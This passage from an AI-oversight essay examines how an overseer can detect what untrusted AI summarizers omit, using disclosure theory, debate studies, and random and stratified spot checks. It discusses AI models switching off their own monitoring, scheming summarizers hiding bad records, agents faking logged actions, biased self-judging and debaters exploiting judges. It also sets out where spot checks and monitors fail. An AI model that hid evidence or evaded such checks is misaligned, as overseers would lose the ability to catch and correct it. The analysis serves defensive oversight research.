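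Someone also has to settle disputes about whether an omission is real. Lin and colleagues, who built the tool for finding omissions in hospital summaries, distinguish whether a piece of information belongs in the summary from whether the summary covers it. Coverage is easier to test. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes changing one fact in the source, such as a quantity, and measuring how much this changes the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should change more if the summary covers the fact. Someone has to name the fact first, which a critic could do.

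Whether the fact belongs in the summary is a matter of judgement, and a model may be a poor judge of its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. This happened even when the judges didn't know which model had written what, so hiding the names wouldn't be enough. *UDA* (2025) reports a bias ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models underrate their own answers. Kim and colleagues also found that judges can overestimate the accuracy of models from the same developer. Neither the summarizer nor a closely related model should therefore rule on a critic's complaint.

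### When competition brings everything out

To see through a single interested party's silence, a reader has to know what the party could have disclosed and which decision it favours. Milgrom and Roberts found that when several parties have verifiable evidence, competition between them can replace this knowledge if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Otherwise, adding competitors generally isn't enough for a reader who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

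*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarizes the main condition, which is that at least one sender must want the truth known, whatever it is. Suppose one summarizer wants the new model released and the other wants it held back, and both know about the 12 runs. The one that opposes release will show them to the overseer, who doesn't need to have heard of the batch or to understand anyone's strategy. If both summarizers want the release, neither will mention the runs. This is likely to happen with two copies of one model, or with two models that have both learned to prefer tidy results. Developers can reward one model for presenting evidence against release, but they can't be sure that the reward outweighs an aim the model already has.

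Competing senders can even reveal less than senders who cooperate. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of consumers. Half of all consumers buy whichever drug looks better. The others buy the better drug only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company can reveal nothing, or let every consumer find out whether its own drug works for them. The table shows the share of consumers who buy from company 1, then from company 2:

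| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does. Consumers therefore learn nothing, although both companies would sell more if both revealed. If each company can also test its rival's drug, each gains by exposing the other, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.

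Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition can't leave the reader less informed than collusion, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender could produce any more informative outcome by itself. Two research agents that compete for approval don't meet this condition if each reports only on its own experiments, for the same reason the drug companies don't. They come much closer to meeting it if both have access to the whole archive.

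The theorem also assumes that senders report at the same time and that none of them can bury the others' evidence under useless messages. If they take turns, each may withhold evidence to avoid prompting further disclosures. Overseers can make the reports effectively simultaneous by collecting both summaries before either model sees the other's. A strict length limit helps keep either model from burying the other's evidence.

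### When the two models know different things

Two summarizers of a large archive will usually notice different records. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models senders who may each receive their own evidence and can hide it but not forge it. If messages are free, each sender discloses exactly as much as it would alone, so a second sender is a pure gain for the reader, but this changes when messages are costly.

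Suppose a summarizer is trying to get a project approved, and given its evidence, the project has a 50% chance of being sound. If it doesn't disclose that evidence, the overseer will put the chance at 40%. If disclosing has a drawback that is as bad for the summarizer as a ten-point drop in the overseer's estimate, perhaps because space is limited, then disclosing and staying silent are equally good for it. Now add a second summarizer. The first expects that if it stays silent, the second's report will, on average, move the overseer's estimate towards 50%, say from 40% to 44%. Silence is now the better choice, so the first summarizer discloses less than before.

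A penalty for hiding evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the evidence points to 30%, silence would again lead to an estimate of 40%, and the penalty is ten points. The summarizer is again indifferent, because it gets 30 points either way. If a second report is likely to lower the estimate to 36%, silence yields only 26 points, so the summarizer discloses.

If senders incur a loss for disclosing information, a reader can be worse off with two senders than with one, even if the two have opposite aims. A second sender always helps the reader if the loss is for concealing information instead. An overseer who adds a summarizer should therefore make it easy for the models to report an extra record and penalize them if a hidden one is discovered.

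Adding many more summarizers doesn't solve the problem either. In Chen (2025), *Communication with Multiple Senders*, many senders with the same interests each see a noisy signal and vote for or against a proposal, and the receiver decides after seeing the count. In some situations the receiver would want the proposal and the senders wouldn't. A sender's vote matters only when the count is close, and with many senders a close count is strong enough evidence about the situation to outweigh the sender's own signal. Each vote therefore conveys almost nothing, and the receiver can't fully learn the truth however many senders vote. The senders vote without citing evidence, so this result is more relevant to a panel of models that each answer "safe" or "unsafe" than to summarizers that cite records.

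### Two senders in a laboratory

People may benefit less from competition than the theory allows. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) report an experiment with 192 students in groups of three. In each round, two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker guessed whether it was positive or negative. Whatever the number was, one sender gained if the guess was "positive" and the other if it was "negative". Senders could lie, but larger lies cost them more.

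Decision-makers were wrong 27.8% of the time when only one sender could report and 26.0% when both could. The senders together spent about twice as much on lying when they competed. Decision-makers almost always followed the two reports when they agreed, but when the reports conflicted, they chose "negative" 51.3% of the time, close to chance. In theory, they could have made the right choice every time with either one or two senders.

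These decision-makers couldn't look at the number, so they could only guess when faced with a conflict. An overseer with two conflicting summaries can open the records behind them. Albertazzi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sheth (2021) in which senders could stay silent but not lie. In that experiment, competition did increase disclosure and help the receivers. Both results favour requiring summarizers to cite original records.

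### Debates before a judge who cannot read the source

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have often tested debate by having the debaters read a story that the judge can't see. They usually compare it with a single adviser, who argues for one answer whether or not it is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2022, short debates failed to help judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that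 when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains with hidden texts came from debaters bringing up evidence rather than from judges getting better at checking arguments. An overseer with an unread archive needs a second model mainly to bring up evidence. But each of those debates began with a specific question and two candidate answers. An overseer who has never heard of the disabled monitoring tool can't set a debate about it, and has to hope that a debater will mention it in response to a broader question, such as whether the model is safe to release.

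Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and a range of AI models as judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers didn't hide a text from the judges, but the human judges weren't experts.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
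| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for individual people is large, but it took them from below chance to only a little above it. The single adviser argued for the false statement in half of the sessions, so it was bound to compare badly with an adviser free to give its honest view. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single adviser didn't improve it. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate.

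A more recent experiment did keep the source from the judges, and tested whether debaters could exploit the judges' weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), models argued about who committed the crime in a detective story. They could interpret the facts but not invent any. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy or an attempt to anchor the judge on early information. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

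The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average trick might have a smaller effect. However, a model trained for thousands of rounds to win debates might move verdicts more. The opening statements point to another risk for overseers, because the judges knew the story only through true facts that each side had selected to favour its suspect.

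Models may do better if they try to settle their differences instead of trying to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two advisers look for the specific point they disagreed on and allowed each to revise its answer. Weaker AI judges then reached 62.1% accuracy on expert-level questions, compared with 49.2% for ordinary debate. An overseer could use the same method to reduce two conflicting summaries to one question about a few records. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest. If both advisers are optimizing for approval, they can converge on the wrong answer. The overseer would then lose the disagreement that might have exposed the problem, so it is safer to keep both original summaries.

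### Agents that review one another's work

Developers could instead have agents check each other as they work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested that approach with five Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which one to give up.

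A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers, although all the agents in each comparison were copies of the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

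Srinivasan and colleagues tried having assigned reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager approve each piece of work, both with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap between teams and single agents. This may be because agents in teams were less likely, according to their logs, to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents.

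The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught to about 32 percentage points above the ordinary team's. It worked less well for one model on the news task.

These agents were building software and weren't trying to hide anything from an overseer. But summarizers that divide up an archive could fail in the same way, with each describing its own 1,000 records accurately and none working out what the records mean together. A developer who can afford a second model might therefore do better to give it the whole archive, a written list of what would count as a reason not to release, and sole responsibility for looking for such reasons.

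## What can random reading of the raw content catch?

Random reading is likely to catch a problem that affects many records but likely to miss one confined to a few. An overseer who reads 100 of the 10,000 research records has about a 63% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of them, but only a 1% chance of finding a single bad record. No model chooses which records the overseer reads, so a record that the summarizer overlooked is as likely to be drawn as any other. A trusted editor or a second summarizer may overlook the same record.

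### The chance of finding a bad record

A spot check means reading a randomly drawn piece of raw content, chosen without the summarizer's influence. Call a record bad if the overseer would want to know about it and the summary doesn't mention it. Let q be the share of bad records in the archive, and let r now stand for the chance that the overseer recognises a bad record when reading it. One random read reveals a problem with probability rq and reveals nothing with probability 1 − rq. The chance that n reads all reveal nothing is (1 − rq)^n, so:

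P(finding at least one bad record) = 1 − (1 − rq)^n

With 100 reads, the formula gives these chances:

| Bad records among the 10,000 | If the overseer recognises every one | If the overseer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 11% | 6% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The formula assumes that the overseer could draw the same record twice, which makes almost no difference when they read 1% of the archive but matters for larger samples. If the archive contained only one bad record, the overseer would have to read 9,500 different records to have a 95% chance of finding it. To have the same chance of finding at least one of the 12 runs in which the new model switched off its monitoring, they would have to read about 2,200, which would take 220 hours.

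A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an overseer reads 100 random records and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all the records are bad, even if they would have recognised any bad record they read. In a set of 10,000 records, up to 300 could still be bad. In general, n clean reads put a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the share of bad records.

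Spot checks would have worked well on the logs from the Hugging Face incident, because at least 7.4% of them contained clear evidence of faked actions. A reader who could recognise the signs would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one such log in a random sample of 40.

The formula also treats each act of recognition as independent, which often makes its estimate too optimistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the overseer understands why a disabled monitoring tool matters, and that they recognise every such run if they do and none if they don't. With 100 bad records and 100 reads, the chance of success is half of 63%, or about 32%. Reading more records could never raise it above 50%, so a second reader with different expertise would help more than another hundred reads.

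Developers can estimate r by planting records with known faults in the overseer's sample, much as OverclaimBench planted defects for agents to find. Ten planted records give only a rough estimate, though. An overseer who catches five could plausibly have a true recognition rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The overseer needs to recognise only one example. Once they know that monitoring stopped early in one run, they can use ordinary software to list every run in which that happened. The list would include all 12, and the conditions recorded for each run would show that they came from the same batch.

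Careless errors and learned slants usually leave many examples to find, especially over repeated use. If a summarizer leaves the same kind of record out of its summaries of 20 archives, and that kind makes up 1% of each archive, 2,000 random reads across the 20 reviews are virtually certain to include some of the omitted records. If a scheming summarizer hides one record in one archive, the overseers have only a single 1% chance of reading it.

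### How to run a spot check

The summarizer must finish its summary before anyone draws the sample. If it had access to the list of 100 records the overseer would read, it could describe those accurately and distort the rest. The overseer's software should store a copy of the summary that the model can't edit, and only then generate the random numbers.

The draw also needs a complete list of the records, taken from the system that stored them. If the summarizer writes the list, it can leave records out, and those records can't be drawn. The overseer can pick from the list with dice or a random number generator that the agents can't access. Asking a model to "pick 100 at random" is not an adequate substitute, because the overseer can't tell whether the model chose the records randomly or deliberately.

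The overseer should then open the original records, without highlights, excerpts or explanations from the model. An overseer with six minutes may read only the beginning of a long log, and an agent could learn that nobody reads past the first page. It is therefore better to also draw a random passage within the log, with enough surrounding text to make sense of it.

The overseer should write down what seems important in a record before comparing it with the summary. Someone who looks at the summary first may decide that whatever it omits is unimportant. The overseer can also read some records before opening the summary at all, so that the summary doesn't shape their first impression.

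These precautions stop the summarizer from choosing the sample, but they don't ensure that the records are accurate. If an agent misreported an action in the log, an overseer who samples that entry will read the false version.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

An overseer can improve the odds by dividing the archive into groups and reading more from the riskier ones, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose the overseer's software sorts test runs by the permissions the model had. One group contains the 40 runs with administrator access, including the 12 bad ones. If the overseer reads ten of those 40 at random, the chance of missing all 12 bad runs is:

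(28/40) × (27/39) × (26/38) × … × (19/31) ≈ 1.5%

Ten reads in the right group therefore have a 98% chance of catching at least one bad run, compared with 11% for 100 reads across the whole archive. Even if the overseer recognised only half of the bad runs, the chance with ten reads would be roughly 80%.

The overseer can choose this group without knowing about the problem, because they only need to suspect that a model with more permissions can do more damage. Other useful groups include experiments that agents abandoned, results that changed after a rerun, and runs with incomplete logs. The last of these groups would include all 12 bad runs.

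Software should form the groups from facts that the agents can't edit, such as permissions and running times. An untrusted model could also suggest where to look, as long as every record still has some chance of being selected. If the overseer read only the records that the model rated as risky, the model could hide a bad record by rating it as safe.

Uneven sampling distorts the overall rate unless the overseer corrects for it:

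estimated rate = Σ (group's share of the archive) × (share of bad records in the group's sample)

Suppose the overseer finds three bad records among ten runs with administrator access and none among 90 other records. The uncorrected rate is 3%. Runs with administrator access make up only 0.4% of all records, and 30% of those sampled were bad, so the corrected rate is 0.4% × 30%, or 0.12%, which matches the 12 bad records. The 30% matters more if the company plans to give the model administrator access.

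### Checking the summary or checking the archive

An overseer can sample claims from the summary and look up their evidence, or sample records from the archive and see whether the summary covers them. Financial auditors do both. They check recorded sales against invoices to detect sales that never happened, and check bills against the accounts to detect debts the company left out.

Sampling a summary's claims finds false statements with less reading than sampling records at random. Suppose a summary makes 40 claims, four of which are false, and each claim depends on three records. An overseer who checks ten random claims reads 30 records, which takes three hours, and has a 70% chance of checking at least one false claim. Reading 30 random records instead would give only about a 4% chance of drawing any of the 12 records behind the false claims.

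To find omissions, the overseer still has to draw records from the archive and judge whether the summary would have led them to expect each one.

### A listener who can check one of two facts

Random checks aren't always the best choice when the overseer can make very few of them. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who always wants a request accepted and a listener who wants to accept it only if it is justified. Whether it is justified depends on two facts that the speaker knows. The listener hears the speaker's account and can then verify at most one. Before the speaker says anything, the listener chooses a rule for which fact to check and how to respond to the result. The speaker knows the rule and says whatever gives the best chance of acceptance.

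Suppose a project deserves approval only if it is both robust and honest. Compare a project that is both with one that is only robust and one that is only honest. A summarizer can describe all three as "robust and honest". In response to that description, the overseer's rule is to reject the project outright with probability a, check robustness with probability b, and check honesty with probability c, where a + b + c = 1. If the check confirms the description, the overseer approves. The chances of a mistake are:

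| Project | Mistake | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Robust and honest | The overseer rejects it | a |
| Only robust | The overseer approves it after checking robustness | At least b |
| Only honest | The overseer approves it after checking honesty | At least c |

The three chances add up to at least 1, whatever rule the overseer picks. Approving some projects without a check would make things worse, because it would help both flawed projects. Glazer and Rubinstein call this lower bound the L-principle, and the three projects form an L on a grid with robustness on one axis and honesty on the other.

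If these were the only projects and all three were equally common, the overseer would make the wrong decision at least a third of the time. With two facts, the best rule never has a higher error rate than this. Let δ be the share of projects that deserve approval. Rejecting everything gives an error rate of δ, and checking a random fact gives at most (1 − δ)/2. The lower of the two can't exceed 1/3.

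Random checking works best when one fact is uninformative without the other. In one of the paper's examples, a lawyer argues that a judge should release a suspect because two witnesses contradict each other, but the judge has time to investigate only one witness. Suppose each testimony can take any of I forms and all I² combinations are equally likely. In I of these combinations the testimonies match, so the lawyer has to misstate at least one of them to claim a contradiction. If the judge tosses a coin to decide which witness to investigate, the lawyer escapes detection half the time, and the judge makes I/2 mistakes on average. Without randomness, the lawyer can work out in advance which witness the judge will investigate and misstate the other testimony. The judge then makes at least I − 1 mistakes, whatever the rule. With ten possible testimonies, the judge makes an average of five mistakes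 in 100 combinations with a coin and at least nine without one.

A fixed rule can do better than a random check when each fact is a score and higher scores always count in the project's favour. Suppose robustness and honesty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a project deserves approval if they add up to at least 1. If the overseer checks one score at random against the summarizer's report, a summarizer with an undeserving project can report one score correctly and inflate the other. Half of all projects are undeserving, and the check misses the inflated score half the time, so random checking has an error rate of 1/4.

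Now suppose the overseer lets the summarizer choose which score to show, but approves only if that score is at least 2/3. There are three ways for this rule to go wrong:

- both scores are below 2/3 but add up to at least 1, so the overseer rejects a deserving project
- robustness is at least 2/3 but honesty is too low, so the overseer approves an undeserving project
- honesty is at least 2/3 but robustness is too low, with the same result.

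Each case covers 1/18 of all projects, for a total error rate of 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle to prove that no rule can do better. The high bar limits what the summarizer gains by choosing the evidence, because a project with one excellent score probably deserves approval.

This advantage may disappear when more facts matter. In another of the paper's examples, a project has three pass-or-fail results, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the project deserves approval if it has at least two passes. The speaker names two results as passes, and the listener checks one of them at random. The listener can err only on the three projects with exactly one pass, and does so half the time, so the error rate is 1.5/8, or about 19%. The best rule without randomness errs in two cases out of eight, or 25%. An archive of 10,000 records contains far more than three relevant facts,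 so the overseer has reason to keep at least some checks unpredictable.

The model assumes that the listener knows which facts matter and that a check always reveals the truth. The speaker's only penalty for a lie is losing the request. An overseer can impose a larger penalty, since one false claim is a good reason to distrust the other 39.

### Sampling what the other side left out

Lawyers face a similar problem in American lawsuits. Each side has to hand over relevant documents, but it searches its own documents, so the other side sees only what the search selected. Lawyers use an elusion test to find out what a search missed. According to the law firm Sidley, the party that ran the search reviews a random sample of the "null set", which contains the documents that matched none of the search terms and those the party read and judged irrelevant.

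Sidley's explanation comes from a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck. The two companies disagreed about whether one of them, Deal Genius, had handed over all the relevant emails. A January 2023 order required Deal Genius to redo part of its search and then run an elusion test. According to FindLaw, the new search produced 54 documents, and the test was still in dispute afterwards.

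Courts have also required the test for simple keyword searches. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a 2018 case involving the City of Rockford, in which the judge found that a random sample would impose a reasonable burden. Lawyers more commonly use such tests to check software that predicts which documents are relevant, but Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* points out that keyword searches inevitably miss some relevant documents too.

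The overseer could run the same test on a navigator. Suppose the navigator passes on 100 records and leaves out 9,900. The overseer reads 100 of the omitted records at random and finds one that matters. That suggests the navigator left out about 99 important records:

recall = important records passed on / (important records passed on + important records left out)

If all 100 of the navigator's records are important, the estimated recall is 100/199, or about 50%. But if the overseer reads those records too and finds that only 80 are important, the estimate falls to 80/179, or about 45%. This is one way that testing only the null set can overestimate recall, which ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns about. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed.

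Both estimates are very uncertain because they depend on one important record in a sample of 100. The navigator could plausibly have left out anywhere from three to about 540 important records, so its recall could be as low as 13% or as high as 96%. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* notes that random sampling becomes more burdensome when relevant documents are rare. A low share of important records in the null set can also be falsely reassuring. If the archive has only 12 important records and the navigator leaves out all of them, its recall is zero even though 99.9% of the records it left out are unimportant.

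EDRM's *Validation of Results*, a guide to checking document searches, describes a further test: when search criteria change, reviewers sample the documents that the old criteria selected and the new ones don't. Whenever developers update the navigator, an overseer could likewise sample the records that only the old version would have passed along. This sample would be much smaller than the full null set and would show whether the update had introduced a blind spot.

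In the legal version, the party that ran the search usually reviews the sample itself. This is tolerable partly because its lawyers must vouch for the search and a court can punish them. But an untrusted navigator that judged its own omissions could call them all unimportant, so the overseer, or someone they trust, has to read the sample.

Auditors often give larger items a higher chance of selection. If a company has $10 million in unpaid invoices, an auditor might start at a random dollar and select the invoice containing every 100,000th dollar after it. An invoice for $100,000 or more is certain to be selected, while one for $1,000 has a 1% chance. An overseer could likewise give a higher chance of selection to records that many later experiments relied on, since errors in those would do the most damage.

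This method catches exaggerated amounts better than missing ones, because an invoice that the company recorded at zero can't be selected. The 12 runs in the research archive could be missed in the same way if agents never cited them again. The overseer should therefore reserve some reads for records drawn with equal probability.

### Why some proofs need only a few checks

Computer scientists showed in the early 1990s that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a reader can check it by looking at only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The rewritten version is called a probabilistically checkable proof. A correct one always passes the check. If the statement is false, any attempted proof fails at least half the time, so the chance that it passes ten independent checks is less than one in 1,000.

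This works because the rewriting spreads every error across much of the text. For example, one simple code turns a three-bit message into eight bits, one for each possible set of positions in the message, including the empty set. Each bit is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number. With the sets in a suitable order, the message 101 becomes 01011010. The message 100 differs from 101 in only one place, but its code is 00001111, which differs in four places out of eight. At any message length, the codes of two different messages differ in exactly half of their places.

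The code raises q in the detection formula to 1/2, so ten random reads have a 99.9% chance of finding a difference. A reader needs a few more random reads to check that the text follows the code. A full probabilistically checkable proof also encodes the steps needed to verify the original argument.

Ordinary records don't have this property. If one of the 10,000 records describes a dangerous failure, the other 9,999 can look exactly as they would have without it, and q is 1/10,000. Encoding the archive would make it easier to detect differences between two copies, but it would also preserve any false records. And no one knows how to formally prove the statement "this model is safe to release."

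The technique could help with narrower claims about computations. A summarizer might prove that running a particular program on the stored records gave a certain result, such as that monitoring stayed on throughout 99.4% of 2,000 runs. The overseer could trust the figure without repeating the count, but wouldn't know that the exceptions all came from one batch of 40 runs.

### When a company chooses what the public sees

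People also select evidence for one another, and one case shows how much this can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic released its *Risk Report*, a redacted version of its assessment of the risks from its own models. The report includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI, with a section on important limitations. Three researchers at the evaluation group METR then reviewed the internal version.

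Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the long, detailed public version led them to think that its monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In this case, a company rather than an AI chose what to leave out.

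The reviewers relied solely on the internal report, which Anthropic had also written, so the company had chosen the examples in that version too. A random sample of the monitored activity could have shown whether those examples were typical. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that they didn't change any of their conclusions during the company's check.

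In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. On the same day, METR published an analysis of how quickly Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing "We redacted a lot". McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

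METR has the right to describe important redactions, so it can tell readers that something is missing and whether it affected the conclusions, even though the public can't see the missing evidence. A summarizer could similarly list what it left out, but someone other than the summarizer would have to confirm that the list was complete.

### How to spend 100 reads

An overseer with time for 100 records shouldn't spend all of them on one kind of check. If two summarizers have described the archive separately, a reasonable starting point would be:

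| Reads | Which records | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Random draws from the whole archive, ten of them before opening either summary | Widespread problems that both models missed |
| 20 | Random draws from risky groups, including ten runs with administrator access | Problems concentrated in a small part of the archive |
| 30 | Records behind about ten disagreements between the summaries | Omissions and errors that only one model made |
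| 20 | Evidence cited for six randomly chosen claims, with two reads to spare | False or exaggerated claims |

These numbers are a judgement, and no experiment has tested them. But the detection formula, adjusted for small groups, shows what the overseer gains and loses compared with 100 random draws. The following figures assume perfect recognition and count only the reads intended for each problem:

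| Problem | 100 random draws | The mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all records are bad | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 12 of the 40 runs with administrator access are bad | 11% | 98% |
| Four of the summary's 40 claims are false | At most 11% | 49% |
| One record anywhere in the archive is bad, and both summaries omit it | 1% | 0.3% |

The mixed plan is much better at catching concentrated problems and only slightly worse at catching widespread ones, but the improvement depends on choosing the right groups. If the overseer didn't separate runs by their permissions, the 30 draws from the whole archive would have only about a 4% chance of including any of the 12 runs.

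The overseer should change the plan as they learn more. If one of the first random draws reveals a disabled monitoring tool, it makes sense to search for similar runs and read those next. If one of the six claims turns out to be false, the overseer can check more claims or send the summary back.

If the two summaries hardly disagree, the overseer won't need all 30 reads set aside for disagreements. Two models often miss the same records, so the best use of the remaining reads is to check more records chosen at random, from both the risky groups and the whole archive.
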